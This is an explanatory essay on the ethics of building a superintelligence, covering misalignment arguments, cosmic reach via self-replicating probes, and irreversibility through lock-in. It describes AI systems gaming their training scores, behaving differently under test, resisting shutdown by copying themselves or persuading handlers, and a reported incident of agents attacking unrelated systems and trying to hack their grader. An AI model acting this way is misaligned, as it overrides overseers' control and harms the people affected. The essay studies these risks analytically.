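# Can it be morally wrong to create a superintelligence whose effects could be cosmic and irreversible?

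## The act to be judged and what would make it wrong

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Nobody has built one yet, but several AI companies are trying to, and some of their leaders have said publicly that it could end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who once called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", along with similar remarks from his competitors. Most arguments about dangerous technology concern harm that is limited in whom it affects, where, and for how long. A machine that could outthink all of humanity might act far beyond Earth, and some of its effects might be permanent.

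Philosophers were asking whether to create a superintelligence well before engineers had made much progress toward one. An early paper by Nick Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), requires a superintelligence to vastly outperform people in fields that include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they do not qualify either, because they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect. Nobody can have a conversation with the scientific community, for example. The definition applies regardless of what the system runs on.

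### Why it might go wrong and be hard to stop

A misaligned system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. The worry that a superintelligence would be misaligned starts with how developers make AI systems. They train modern systems rather than writing in their goals line by line. Training largely means letting a system try things and rewarding the attempts that score well. The score is a stand-in for what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to score well, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

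The reward in training depends on what a system does, not why it does it, and many different goals lead to the same good behaviour. A system that aims to help its users and one that aims at a high score may look identical until they are used in conditions that training didn't cover. Testing is of limited help because leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

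A superintelligence might end up with a goal that nobody chose. Bostrom's example is a machine that only aims to make as many paperclips as possible, and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would not need malice to do this. Rendall and colleagues borrow Stephen Hawking's comparison to the person in charge of a hydroelectric project, who may flood an anthill without having anything against ants. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, more power and a better chance of surviving, so a system with a harmless-sounding goal would still have reason to gather resources that people need. Nor would it have to be conscious, just as a chess program can beat its opponent whether or not it feels anything.

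Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a 2026 incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. The incident is indirect evidence about superintelligence, since nobody knows which of today's faults better training will remove, but it is very close to what one would expect from the argument about scores and goals.

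People might be unable to switch off a superintelligence. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), an article on superintelligence and legal personality, distinguishes the problem of control, whether people could contain or deactivate a system more capable than they are, from that of alignment, whether its goals would stay consistent with human values. Licences, liability and sanctions all depend on the state being able to compel obedience, and a superintelligence might predict and neutralise any attempt to limit it. Being switched off would thwart nearly every goal it could have. Rendall and colleagues expect that it could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Bostrom thought that even a machine on an isolated computer, able to exchange only text with its handlers, might talk them into releasing it.

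Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence would protect its own goals. If its top goal is X, and changing that goal to Y would make X less likely, it has no reason to change. He found this reassuring, because a friendly machine would stay friendly, but the paperclip machine would resist correction for the same reason. He restricted the argument to systems with a definite, explicit top goal. Today's training methods do not reliably produce one, so the argument does not fully apply to the systems they create.

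The Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes the most pessimistic position. Its *The Problem* (2024) says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Part of the reasoning is that progress has no natural stopping point at the human level. The program AlphaGo Zero, for example, started with no knowledge of the board game Go and was better than every human player three days later. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most of life lacks, so the example may make the argument look stronger than it is.

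Many people doubt that the danger is real, partly because nobody has shown that a superintelligence's goals would clash with human ones. Some writers expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to arrive at sound moral values by itself, though philosophers dispute this, and a machine might also know what is right and not act on it. Others doubt that change would be fast, because even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they alter anything. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues, who report these doubts, reply to Fearon that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that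 it poses none.

People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can still ask whether it would be wrong to go ahead if the chance were of a given size. A sceptic and a pessimist can agree on the answer even if their own estimates are far apart. Only someone who is sure the chance is zero can drop the question.

### Bostrom's verdict, and how near the decision is

Despite the paperclip story, Bostrom favoured building superintelligence. He wrote that it could help to end disease, poverty and ageing, and that if it is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take the risk anyway. The order in which the dangers arrive is still open. He compared superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, or manufacture at the molecular scale, which people might turn into weapons. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with the nanotechnology,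 but if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. He therefore concluded that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Suppose, using invented figures, that superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of destroying humanity and nanotechnology a 5 per cent risk. Humanity's chance of survival is then 80 per cent if superintelligence comes first and 76 per cent (0.95 × 0.80) if it comes second. The argument for building superintelligence first assumes that its risk stays at 20 per cent. If researchers use the years of delay to cut that risk to 10 per cent, developing nanotechnology first gives the better chance of survival, at 85.5 per cent. "With great care" and "as soon as possible" can therefore conflict. Bostrom's page for the paper now describes it as an argument for solving alignment before anyone creates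 a superintelligence.

In 2003 he could say only that the chance of seeing a superintelligence within the lifetime of some people then alive was not negligible. Forecasters now discuss timelines of months. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's systems improved about twice as fast in the year to October as in the year before, and that AI's own contribution to the research is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

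The AI Futures Project's forecasters read the same findings similarly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a stage short of superintelligence, roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

There are two reasons for caution about all this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models put the probability of the present pace below 4 per cent. The models erred by predicting progress that was too slow, which is not reassuring, but the error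 also makes them unreliable guides to next year.

### Destroying, gambling and contributing

People who argue about whether it is wrong to create a superintelligence often have different acts in mind. A developer might release a system knowing that it will destroy humanity, or release one that could either destroy humanity or turn out well. Someone else might contribute in a small way to such a project by writing some of the code, selling it chips, or lending it money.

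Knowingly causing destruction looks like the easy case. Almost any moral theory condemns it, and having trouble explaining why would count against a theory. The large companies have disowned it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

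These promises apply only to a developer who is already convinced that things will go wrong, and they leave open how much doubt is enough to stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, but Constantin observes that it does not specify where the first limit lies or who would enforce it.

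The live dispute is about risking disaster. MIRI could see a release as close to knowing destruction while Amodei saw the same release as a responsible decision, because they disagree about the odds. Amodei objects to describing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He is right that the odds are not fixed, but he also grants that nobody can reduce the risk to zero. A developer who has done everything possible to reduce it must still decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to impose on everyone else.

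Contributing raises a different difficulty, because each contributor can say that the project would go ahead without them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the companies as stuck in a collective action problem in which even those that fear catastrophe cannot halt the race alone. Amodei recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. His answer was that a careful company could set an example and leave the world safer than it would otherwise be. If that is true, it is a strong defence. But he concedes that being in the lead also speeds up the field, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports the doubling of the company's pace alongside his own appeals to slow down. A junior engineer has a weaker version of the same defence. Her work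 hardly changes the odds in either direction, so if she does wrong, the wrong may have to lie in taking part at all.

### Bad outcomes, wrong acts and the terms for judging them

A bad outcome is one that people have reason to regret, and a wrong act is one that a person should not have done. Either often occurs without the other. A host asks her guests about allergies, hears of none, and serves a cake with nuts in it. One guest has an allergy he never knew about and spends the night in hospital. The outcome is bad, but she did nothing wrong. Another host knows that his guest is allergic to nuts but serves a cake without bothering to read the label. He acts wrongly even though the cake happens to contain no nuts and nothing bad comes of it.

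A company might release a superintelligence that turns out benign even though nobody should have risked releasing it, or one that turns out lethal despite every reasonable precaution. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, says the problem for ethics is whether killing with AI is permissible in some circumstances, not the killing in itself. Similarly, hardly anyone needs to be persuaded that the death of everyone would be bad, but it is much harder to say whether a person may risk it for the sake of large benefits.

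The careless host imposed a risk on his guest, which means exposing another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. He did not harm his guest, at least on the usual account, which says that harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Imposing a risk cannot always be wrong, or it would be wrong for anyone to drive a car. It matters how large the risk is, what it is for, and whether the people who bear it gain anything or have agreed to it.

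Moral theories also differ over who counts. On the person-affecting view, an act is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Human extinction would then be bad for the people it killed, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse. On the impersonal view, lives that would never begin also count in comparing outcomes, so extinction is worse because it prevents all the good lives that future people would have led.

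To compare gambles by expected value, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a release has a 99 per cent chance of saving 100 million lives and a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected gain is 99 million lives and the expected loss is 80 million, a net gain of 19 million. If we also count 100 billion future lives that extinction would prevent, as the impersonal view requires, the expected loss rises to 1.08 billion, far more than the expected gain. Small contributions to the risk also matter under this method. Someone whose work raises the chance of extinction by one in a billion causes eight deaths in expectation, even if we count only people now alive.

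Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Contractualists usually compare complaints person by person and do not add them up, so the 19 million would not settle the question. They would ask whether a healthy woman who never agreed to the gamble could reasonably reject a principle that lets a company expose her to a 1 per cent chance of death. They would also have to consider a man whose illness only the new machine could cure, and who has a complaint against any principle that forbids building it.

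Anyone judging a particular release has to apply these ideas to a series of questions. The first is how far the effects would reach, since that determines how much is at stake. The next is whether anybody could undo them, or whether they would permanently rule out most other futures. If humanity died out, who would be wronged, and could a civilisation of machines that carried on afterwards make up for the loss? The judge can then ask how high a risk anyone may take, and what harm waiting would do, given that people are dying now of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. The last questions are whose agreement a developer needs and who is to blame if the release goes wrong, including whether an act that might leave nobody to make the accusation can still be called reckless, or wrong at all.

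## Estimating how far the effects could spread

A superintelligence that never left Earth could still kill everyone on it. How much further its effects could spread depends on what spacecraft can do. The best-known estimate comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates how many galaxies could have sent machines here by now, and therefore how surprising it is that none seem to have arrived. The paper uses a future humanity as its test case, but the same arithmetic applies to a machine that has taken over the solar system.

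### Sending a probe to every galaxy

The plan relies on self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find where they land. Only one working probe has to reach each galaxy, because it can build the next generation to visit that galaxy's stars. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the replicator, the part that does the copying, would have a mass of 30 grams. They reasoned by analogy with living things such as the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into an oak that makes more acorns. Thirty grams leaves room for an AI and manipulator arms. Their upper bound was 500 tonnes, from a cautious design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

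A probe need not carry fuel for its launch, since fixed guns running on solar power can throw it on its way. It does need fuel to stop. The relativistic rocket equation gives the amount:

Δv = c × tanh(k × ln(m₀/m₁))

Here Δv is the change in speed, c is the speed of light, m₀ is the mass before the burn and m₁ is the mass afterwards. The number k measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel. It is about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for a rocket that annihilates matter with antimatter. To stop from half the speed of light using fission, a probe has to start out about a million times heavier than it ends up, so a 30-gram replicator needs a 31-tonne probe. The same replicator needs a 14-tonne probe to stop from 80 per cent of light speed using fusion, and a 3.2-kilogram probe to stop from 99 per cent using antimatter. Armstrong and Sandberg rounded these masses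 up to 35 tonnes, 15 tonnes and 5 kilograms. Matching the slower speeds to the weaker fuels makes sense, because a fission probe that had to stop from 80 per cent of light speed would weigh 32 million tonnes.

Some probes would hit dust on the way. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram strikes with the energy of a grenade. The number of launches needed for one arrival is exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the area of the probe's front and ρ the density of dangerous grains. If the probe folds down to one square centimetre, the longest journey requires about 31 launches. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed 40 launches for each galaxy at the highest speed and two at the lower speeds.

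"Eternity in Six Hours" proposes dismantling Mercury to power the guns that would launch the probes. A square kilometre of solar panels would run the first mines. The mined material would be made into solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which would beam back power for more mining. Power would therefore grow exponentially, and if each batch of material took five years to process, Mercury would be fully dismantled in 31 years.

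The six hours in the title are the launch time for the fusion design. Its 1.5 billion probes carry as much kinetic energy as the Sun gives off in one hour, but the collectors turn only a third of the sunlight into usable power and the guns waste half of that, so the launch takes six times as long. The table gives the launch times for both sizes of replicator, assuming all of the collectors' power goes to the guns.

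| Rocket for stopping | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass with 30 g replicator | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

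Space is expanding, and the most distant galaxies recede so fast that nothing leaving Earth today will ever reach them. The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that a probe launched now could still reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts its outer limit, which only light could reach, at 16.5 billion light years. That sphere holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those now observable, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Armstrong and Sandberg's total is lower partly because their probes coast and lose speed as space expands, and partly because they count only bright galaxies.

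The number of galaxies a craft could reach depends heavily on its speed. A craft that sustains a tenth of light speed gets a tenth as far as light and reaches a thousandth as many galaxies. Ord calculates that even at light speed, it would take 30 billion years to get to half of the galaxies within reach, more than twice the present age of the universe.

### What is physics and what is guesswork

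The rocket equation, the energy in nuclear fuel and the output of the Sun are known physics. The limits on reach are nearly as certain, though Ord warns that they would need recalculating if the expansion of space did not keep accelerating. The engineering is much less certain. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and that machines can take over any task. The replicator and the automated mining of Mercury both depend on those assumptions, and neither exists yet.

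"Eternity in Six Hours" treats the dust and the efficiency of the rockets as its weakest points, and the formulas show why. Ten times as much dust would raise the number of launches needed for a distant galaxy from 31 to more than 700 trillion. If the fission rocket were half as efficient, its probe would weigh about 9,600 tonnes instead of 31. The mass of the replicator matters less than one might expect. A 500-tonne replicator would lengthen the six hours to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journey.

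It is also unclear whether a machine could still work after coasting for a billion years, or whether copies of copies would stay accurate. One reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) objected that calling the probe "sufficiently advanced" doesn't help, because nobody knows whether anything that advanced is possible. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) offers a decent reply about copying, which is that expansion continues as long as the probes replicate faster than they fail. The paper also treats large self-replicating probes as within immediate human capacities. The reader's objection is stronger for endurance, because even a superintelligence, though a better engineer than any person, couldn't build a probe that is impossible.

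Travelling within our own galaxy is much easier than travelling between galaxies. In 1975 Michael Hart calculated that probes moving at a tenth of light speed could cover the Milky Way in between 650,000 and 2 million years. So even if every intergalactic probe failed, about 250 billion stars would still be within range.

Recent writers tend to rely on this kind of estimate rather than revise it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill also estimates that launching small probes to every star in the galaxy, and to the galaxies beyond, would take minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. Armstrong and Sandberg expected AI and self-replicating machines to arrive over the next few millennia, but MacAskill thinks widespread space settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to accelerate technology.

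### Why a machine might expand or stay at home

A misaligned superintelligence would have a use for other galaxies if its goal had no upper limit. Bostrom's paperclip machine, for example, could always use more metal to make paperclips. Even a machine with modest goals might expand as a precaution. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a civilisation that has no use for the universe but fills it with "police probes" so that no rival can gather resources there to use against it. When launches require so few resources, a small risk of meeting a rival might be reason enough. Spreading out would also help the machine survive a nearby supernova or a war.

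In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI write that a rogue superintelligence would very likely have effects beyond Earth. But they say the specific technologies in the book's story, such as drawing hydrogen out of stars for fuel, are speculative.

Other goals give little reason to leave. A machine that only wants to finish a task, or that cares little about the distant future, gains nothing from a galaxy it will reach in a billion years. Its own copies might also become a threat to it. Carl Sagan and William Newman calculated that a single probe, copying itself without restraint, could turn the galaxy into probes within 2 million years. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they concluded that any species intelligent enough to build such a probe would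 see the danger. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan partly addresses this worry. Their probes fly straight to their targets instead of hopping from star to star, so only two or three generations separate the launcher from the furthest star, and the design has few chances to change as it is copied.

The usual arguments that aliens would expand through space are weaker when applied to a superintelligence. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that aliens would expand because it takes only one faction of one civilisation to start. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, add that selection favours whoever spreads, much as it has among species and cultures on Earth. Both arguments depend on there being many actors. A single superintelligence that has disposed of its rivals may have no factions, and selection can't favour some of its copies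 over others if they all share one fixed design. Whether it expands then depends on its goal, and nobody knows how likely training is to produce a goal without limits. The arguments would apply better to several competing superintelligences.

### Who else would settle the galaxies

The effect of an act is the difference between what follows from it and what would have happened without it. If a superintelligence killed everyone and then broke down, other galaxies might still be settled. In a Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would rebuild civilisation while Earth was still habitable. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos.

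If both chances are exactly 50 per cent, there is a one in four chance that the region stays empty. If the newcomers would do as well with it as humans, preventing extinction is worth only a quarter of what it would otherwise be, which matches the reduction of around 75 per cent that MacAskill suggests. His figures are rough personal judgements, and they fit a pandemic better than a misaligned superintelligence, because a machine that covered the Earth in factories would be unlikely to spare most mammals. MacAskill also expects that an AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. Machines would then occupy the galaxies, and how bad that is depends on what they are like. Such an AI could do more cosmic damage than human extinction alone, because it might also take the place of the later species or the aliens.

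Hanson and colleagues estimate how far away alien civilisations are, although none has been observed. They model civilisations that expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy and stop only when they meet one another. How often such civilisations arise depends on how many very improbable steps lead from dead matter to a civilisation. If there are n of these "hard steps", the chance of completing them all within a time T grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so most civilisations ought to appear long after today, which makes humanity look strangely early. Hanson's explanation is that expanding civilisations will soon have filled the universe, and a species like ours can arise only before they do.

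Hanson and colleagues estimate n, the number of hard steps, from the history of life on Earth. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. If all n steps happen within that time, they should on average be evenly spaced, with a gap of 5.4/(n + 1) billion years at each end. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve steps. About 1.1 billion habitable years remain, which suggests four. Hanson and colleagues use six for most purposes. This evidence is thin because it comes from one planet and the two estimates differ by a factor of three.

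Hanson and colleagues estimate how often expanding civilisations appear by treating the date at which humanity appeared as typical. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no such civilisations in the sky. Slow expanders would show up as patches far larger than the full moon, but fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers see them before they arrive. They conclude that the expanders travel at more than half the speed of light and already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If that is right, neighbouring civilisations would stop a superintelligence from Earth far short of the 4 billion galaxies in the table, and even without it they would eventually have taken much of the territory it did reach.

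The hard steps are in dispute. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) cites a forceful challenge to them by Mills and colleagues in 2025 and offers a model that does not assume hard steps. It needs only the rate at which galaxies launch self-spreading machines, the speed of the machines, and the date at which launches become possible. The share of galaxies that the machines have taken over is 1 − exp(−X), where X is the average number of launches early enough and near enough to have reached a given galaxy by now. If the machines travel at a tenth of light speed, half of all galaxies would be taken over by now if one galaxy in a million had ever launched any. At close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough.

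Kipping's result makes it easier to believe that a single launch could transform an enormous region. It also raises the question of why nobody has already transformed ours. Armstrong and Sandberg found that probes launched 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. Civilisations may be extraordinarily rare, or something may prevent the launches, in which case it might also stop a machine from Earth.

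An untouched Earth is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could only have evolved somewhere the machines had not reached. Some philosophers hold that we should expect to find ourselves in a universe with many observers like us. On that assumption, Kipping's model favours a universe about 63 per cent full. Other philosophers reject the assumption, and *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, analyses Hanson's model under several of the competing theories.

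The sky might only look empty. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that seeing no conspicuous expansion doesn't rule out machines spreading quietly. Hanson and colleagues accept that if expanders are hard to see, we can't infer their speed from an empty-looking sky. MacAskill's 50 per cent is therefore a reasonable way to express ignorance about the aliens, but nobody should treat it as much more than that.

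### How many lives the future could hold

Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future depend almost entirely on where they live and whether they are biological or digital. If humanity stays on Earth for another billion years, he estimates about 10¹⁶ people, assuming a steady population of a billion who each live for a hundred years. If people settle other stars, he thinks they could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ of them. The larger number would allow about 10³⁵ lives if one star in ten has a world that can support a billion people for a billion years. If the people of the future are digital minds, the estimate rises to about 10⁵⁸, assuming that a computer can run a human mind, that such a mind is a person, and that somebody builds the computers on an astronomical scale.

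These numbers are so far apart that disputes about aliens barely affect the comparison. Hanson's alien neighbours might cut the number of galaxies by a factor of 40,000, but that would still leave more than 10³⁰ of 10³⁵ lives. Whether the lives are biological or run as software matters far more. All three numbers are estimates of what is possible rather than forecasts. Whether lives that never begin should count and whether anyone should multiply numbers this large by very small probabilities are separate questions.

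The size of the stakes does not by itself show that nobody should take the risk, because a superintelligence that turned out well could fill the same galaxies with good lives. Suppose a release has a probability p of going well, which is worth g per galaxy, and otherwise does harm of b per galaxy. Its expected value over N galaxies is N × (pg − (1 − p)b). A larger N makes the expected gain or loss bigger but never turns one into the other. The earlier example of a 1 per cent risk of extinction went from a gain to a loss because the 100 billion future lives were all added to the loss side of the sum.

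The loss of future lives counts against building a superintelligence only if those people would have lived without it. If humanity would eventually settle space anyway, a benign superintelligence mainly brings the date forward, and Ord calculates that a year's delay loses only one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. A misaligned one could deprive humanity of nearly all of it, so the size of the universe is a strong reason not to take the risk. But perhaps humanity would never leave Earth without a superintelligence, or would first destroy itself with some other technology, as Bostrom feared it might with nanotechnology. In that case, most of those future lives are a reason to build one.

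## Checking whether the effects could be undone

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how much an effect would fade if left alone and how much of it people could undo if they tried. By that standard, three possible effects of a superintelligence look close to permanent: it could kill everyone, take control and guard its own goals, or send machines into space.

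### Extinction, loss of control and expansion

Even extinction may be partly reversible. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, points out that a forest cleared for farming may grow back looking much the same but with a different ecology, and that people may one day recreate extinct species. A machine that had kept human DNA might likewise be able to produce new humans. But this would not bring back the people who had died, and a machine that killed everyone for their resources would have little reason to recreate the species.

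People who lost control to a superintelligence would still be alive, so in principle they could win it back. Human rulers have always lost power eventually, because they die, their subjects rebel, their rivals invade or some invention upsets their plans. Whether a machine's rule would be permanent depends on whether any of these things could happen to it.

Expansion into space would be hard to undo even if people regained full control of Earth, because the probes would already have left.

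These effects can occur separately. A superintelligence might kill everyone and then break down, or rule the Earth forever without launching any space probes. A permanent effect can also be good, as a permanent end to malaria would be. Permanence is a problem because nobody can correct the effect if it turns out to be a mistake.

### How a machine could hold on to its goals

A feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. This definition comes from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, and MacAskill uses it in his Forethought essay estimating the chance of another species replacing humanity. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work a person can.) Suppose that ten forms of world government each have a 10 per cent chance of prevailing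 in the end. An event that raises one of them to 91 per cent and cuts the others to 1 per cent each has locked in the form of government, even if the winner takes another thousand years to emerge.

The definition also covers a ruler who could change course but never will. It sets no threshold for "notable" uncertainty, and MacAskill accepts that no sharp line separates lock-in from other lasting effects of an early event. So two people can agree about what a machine will do but disagree about whether to call it lock-in.

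Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also describe how lock-in might work. In MacAskill's version, a power that dominates the world wants to preserve some constitution for ever. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It then gives the AGI the means to do so, perhaps by letting it run the country, or by making every police and military robot obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't. It also stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.

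The working systems will keep learning, and their goals may drift as they do. To guard against this, the ruling power occasionally reloads the original AGI to check whether the later systems still hold to the original goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

Keeping the copies intact is easier than ensuring that their checks are reliable. Suppose there are five copies, and each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a given century. If the damage is independent, the chance that most of them are corrupted in the same century is about one in 100,000. Otherwise, the intact majority can be used to repair the rest. But an AGI revived after a million years would know nothing about the world it had to judge, and would have to learn about it from the systems it was inspecting. Briefing several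 copies differently and comparing their verdicts would help against a biased briefing, but it wouldn't catch a reasoning error that every copy shared.

A human government could use this method only after solving alignment, which nobody has done. A misaligned superintelligence might find it easier, because it already has the goals to be preserved, and a copy of its weights would carry them over even if nobody could put them into words. Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would protect its goals covered only systems with an explicit top goal. The possibility of copying weights partly extends the argument to other systems, but a system with muddled goals might have no settled preference for keeping them.

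The case for extremely long stability is still informal. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks that a mostly digital society could remain stable for billions of years because it could keep copies of anything important and roll back every change. But in the same essay, *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues later gave a much fuller argument, but they mainly discuss whether such stability is feasible and say little about how likely it is.

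### Entrenching power a little at a time

MacAskill's other mechanisms mostly concern human rulers backed by advanced AI, so they matter even if alignment succeeds. Death has always limited how long one person's values can dominate. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. A ruler might instead design the next generation to approve of the regime, which would make surveillance unnecessary. People might also rewrite their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could make himself incapable of doubt, and no later evidence would change his beliefs.

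Other developments would remove what usually disrupts a ruler's plans. Once a civilisation had discovered nearly every possible technology, no new invention would upset the balance of power. A world government would have no foreign rivals. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. A rule of "finders keepers" would then make permanent the balance of power that existed when settlers set out.

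A ruler doesn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their position for only ten years, but use that time to make another twenty years very likely, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of failure falls. If the leaders have a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, they have a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty periods, or about 10 million years, and they are almost certain to fall eventually. But if their risk of failure starts at 5 per cent and halves each period, their chance of lasting for ever is about 90 per cent.

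To the objection that civilisation has always been in flux and will probably stay that way, MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is wildly unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still settles in a single slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but he has to rely on the mechanisms themselves to show that history is like a roulette wheel.

He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely possible values spread around their average, so this would reduce the typical distance from the average by about 18 per cent. Most of the future would still be undecided. He also attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, so those two together would remove less than a sixth of the original variance. The estimate is a personal judgement, not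 the result of a model. If it is roughly right, a developer who prevents an AI takeover has dealt with less than half of what this century might permanently settle.

### Calling the probes back

Suppose that a machine launches a probe at speed v₁, and that people regain control T years later and send a faster craft after it at speed v₂. If t is the time since the first launch, the pursuer catches the probe when v₁t = v₂(t − T). The distance from Earth at that point is:

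d = v₁ × v₂ × T / (v₂ − v₁)

If speeds are fractions of the speed of light and the head start is in years, d is in light years. A pursuer travelling at 0.99 of light speed catches a probe travelling at 0.80 with a 100-year head start about 417 light years away, 521 years after the first launch. If the probe travels at 0.99 and the pursuer at 0.999, with the same head start, the pursuer catches up about 11,000 light years away, after slightly more than 11,000 years. These calculations ignore the expansion of space, which makes no practical difference over such distances but would matter over billions of light years.

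The difference in speed matters most. If the better rocket reaches only 0.991 of the speed of light against the probe's 0.99, the chase covers about 98,000 light years, and if both travel at the same speed, it never ends. A radio signal would do little better than the 0.999 craft, catching the probe after 9,900 light years. Even then, the probe would turn back only if it were designed to obey.

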